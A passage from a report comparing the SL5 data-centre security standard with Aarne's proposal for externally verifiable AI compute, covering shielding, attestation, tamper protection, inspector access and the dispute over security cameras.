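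| Hall | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling; radio shielding; interlocking doors; alarms; at least two authorised people present; no outside network | Tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access; verifiable access controls |
| Rack | Shielding of 100 decibels for systems that process the most sensitive models | No separate requirement |
| Server | Accelerators that can deny the host access to their memory | Attestation by processors and network chips |
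| Board and package | Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted; protected keys; signed code; encrypted links | Attestation of the accelerator's identity, updates and running code |

Shielding of 100 decibels lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. The requirements for accelerators may be harder to meet, since Blackwell still relies on the host processor to isolate its memory. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation choose its tamper protection. They also have not settled whether the most sensitive systems need separate racks, rooms or buildings, or how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several secure areas share.

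SL5 protects an owner's models from outsiders, so the owner's security chief or site manager can certify the site. A verifier who distrusts the owner could not rely on that certificate. Visiting inspectors would also need a constant escort from the owner's most trusted staff, making it harder for them to work independently.

Aarne's proposal, a short talk, addresses the problem of outside proof but is much less detailed. It calls for research and precise standards, without which governments cannot mandate the technology or write it into agreements. Its combination of evidence is still useful because the 2025 memory-bus attacks showed that an owner can forge a host's attestation, and a trustworthy camera could show whether anyone had reached the memory slots.

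The two proposals conflict over those cameras. SL5 bans cameras and microphones from its secure areas, though the rule is aimed at conferencing equipment. A standard for governed compute would need an exception for wired security cameras, perhaps with the footage kept inside the hall until both parties agreed to release it.
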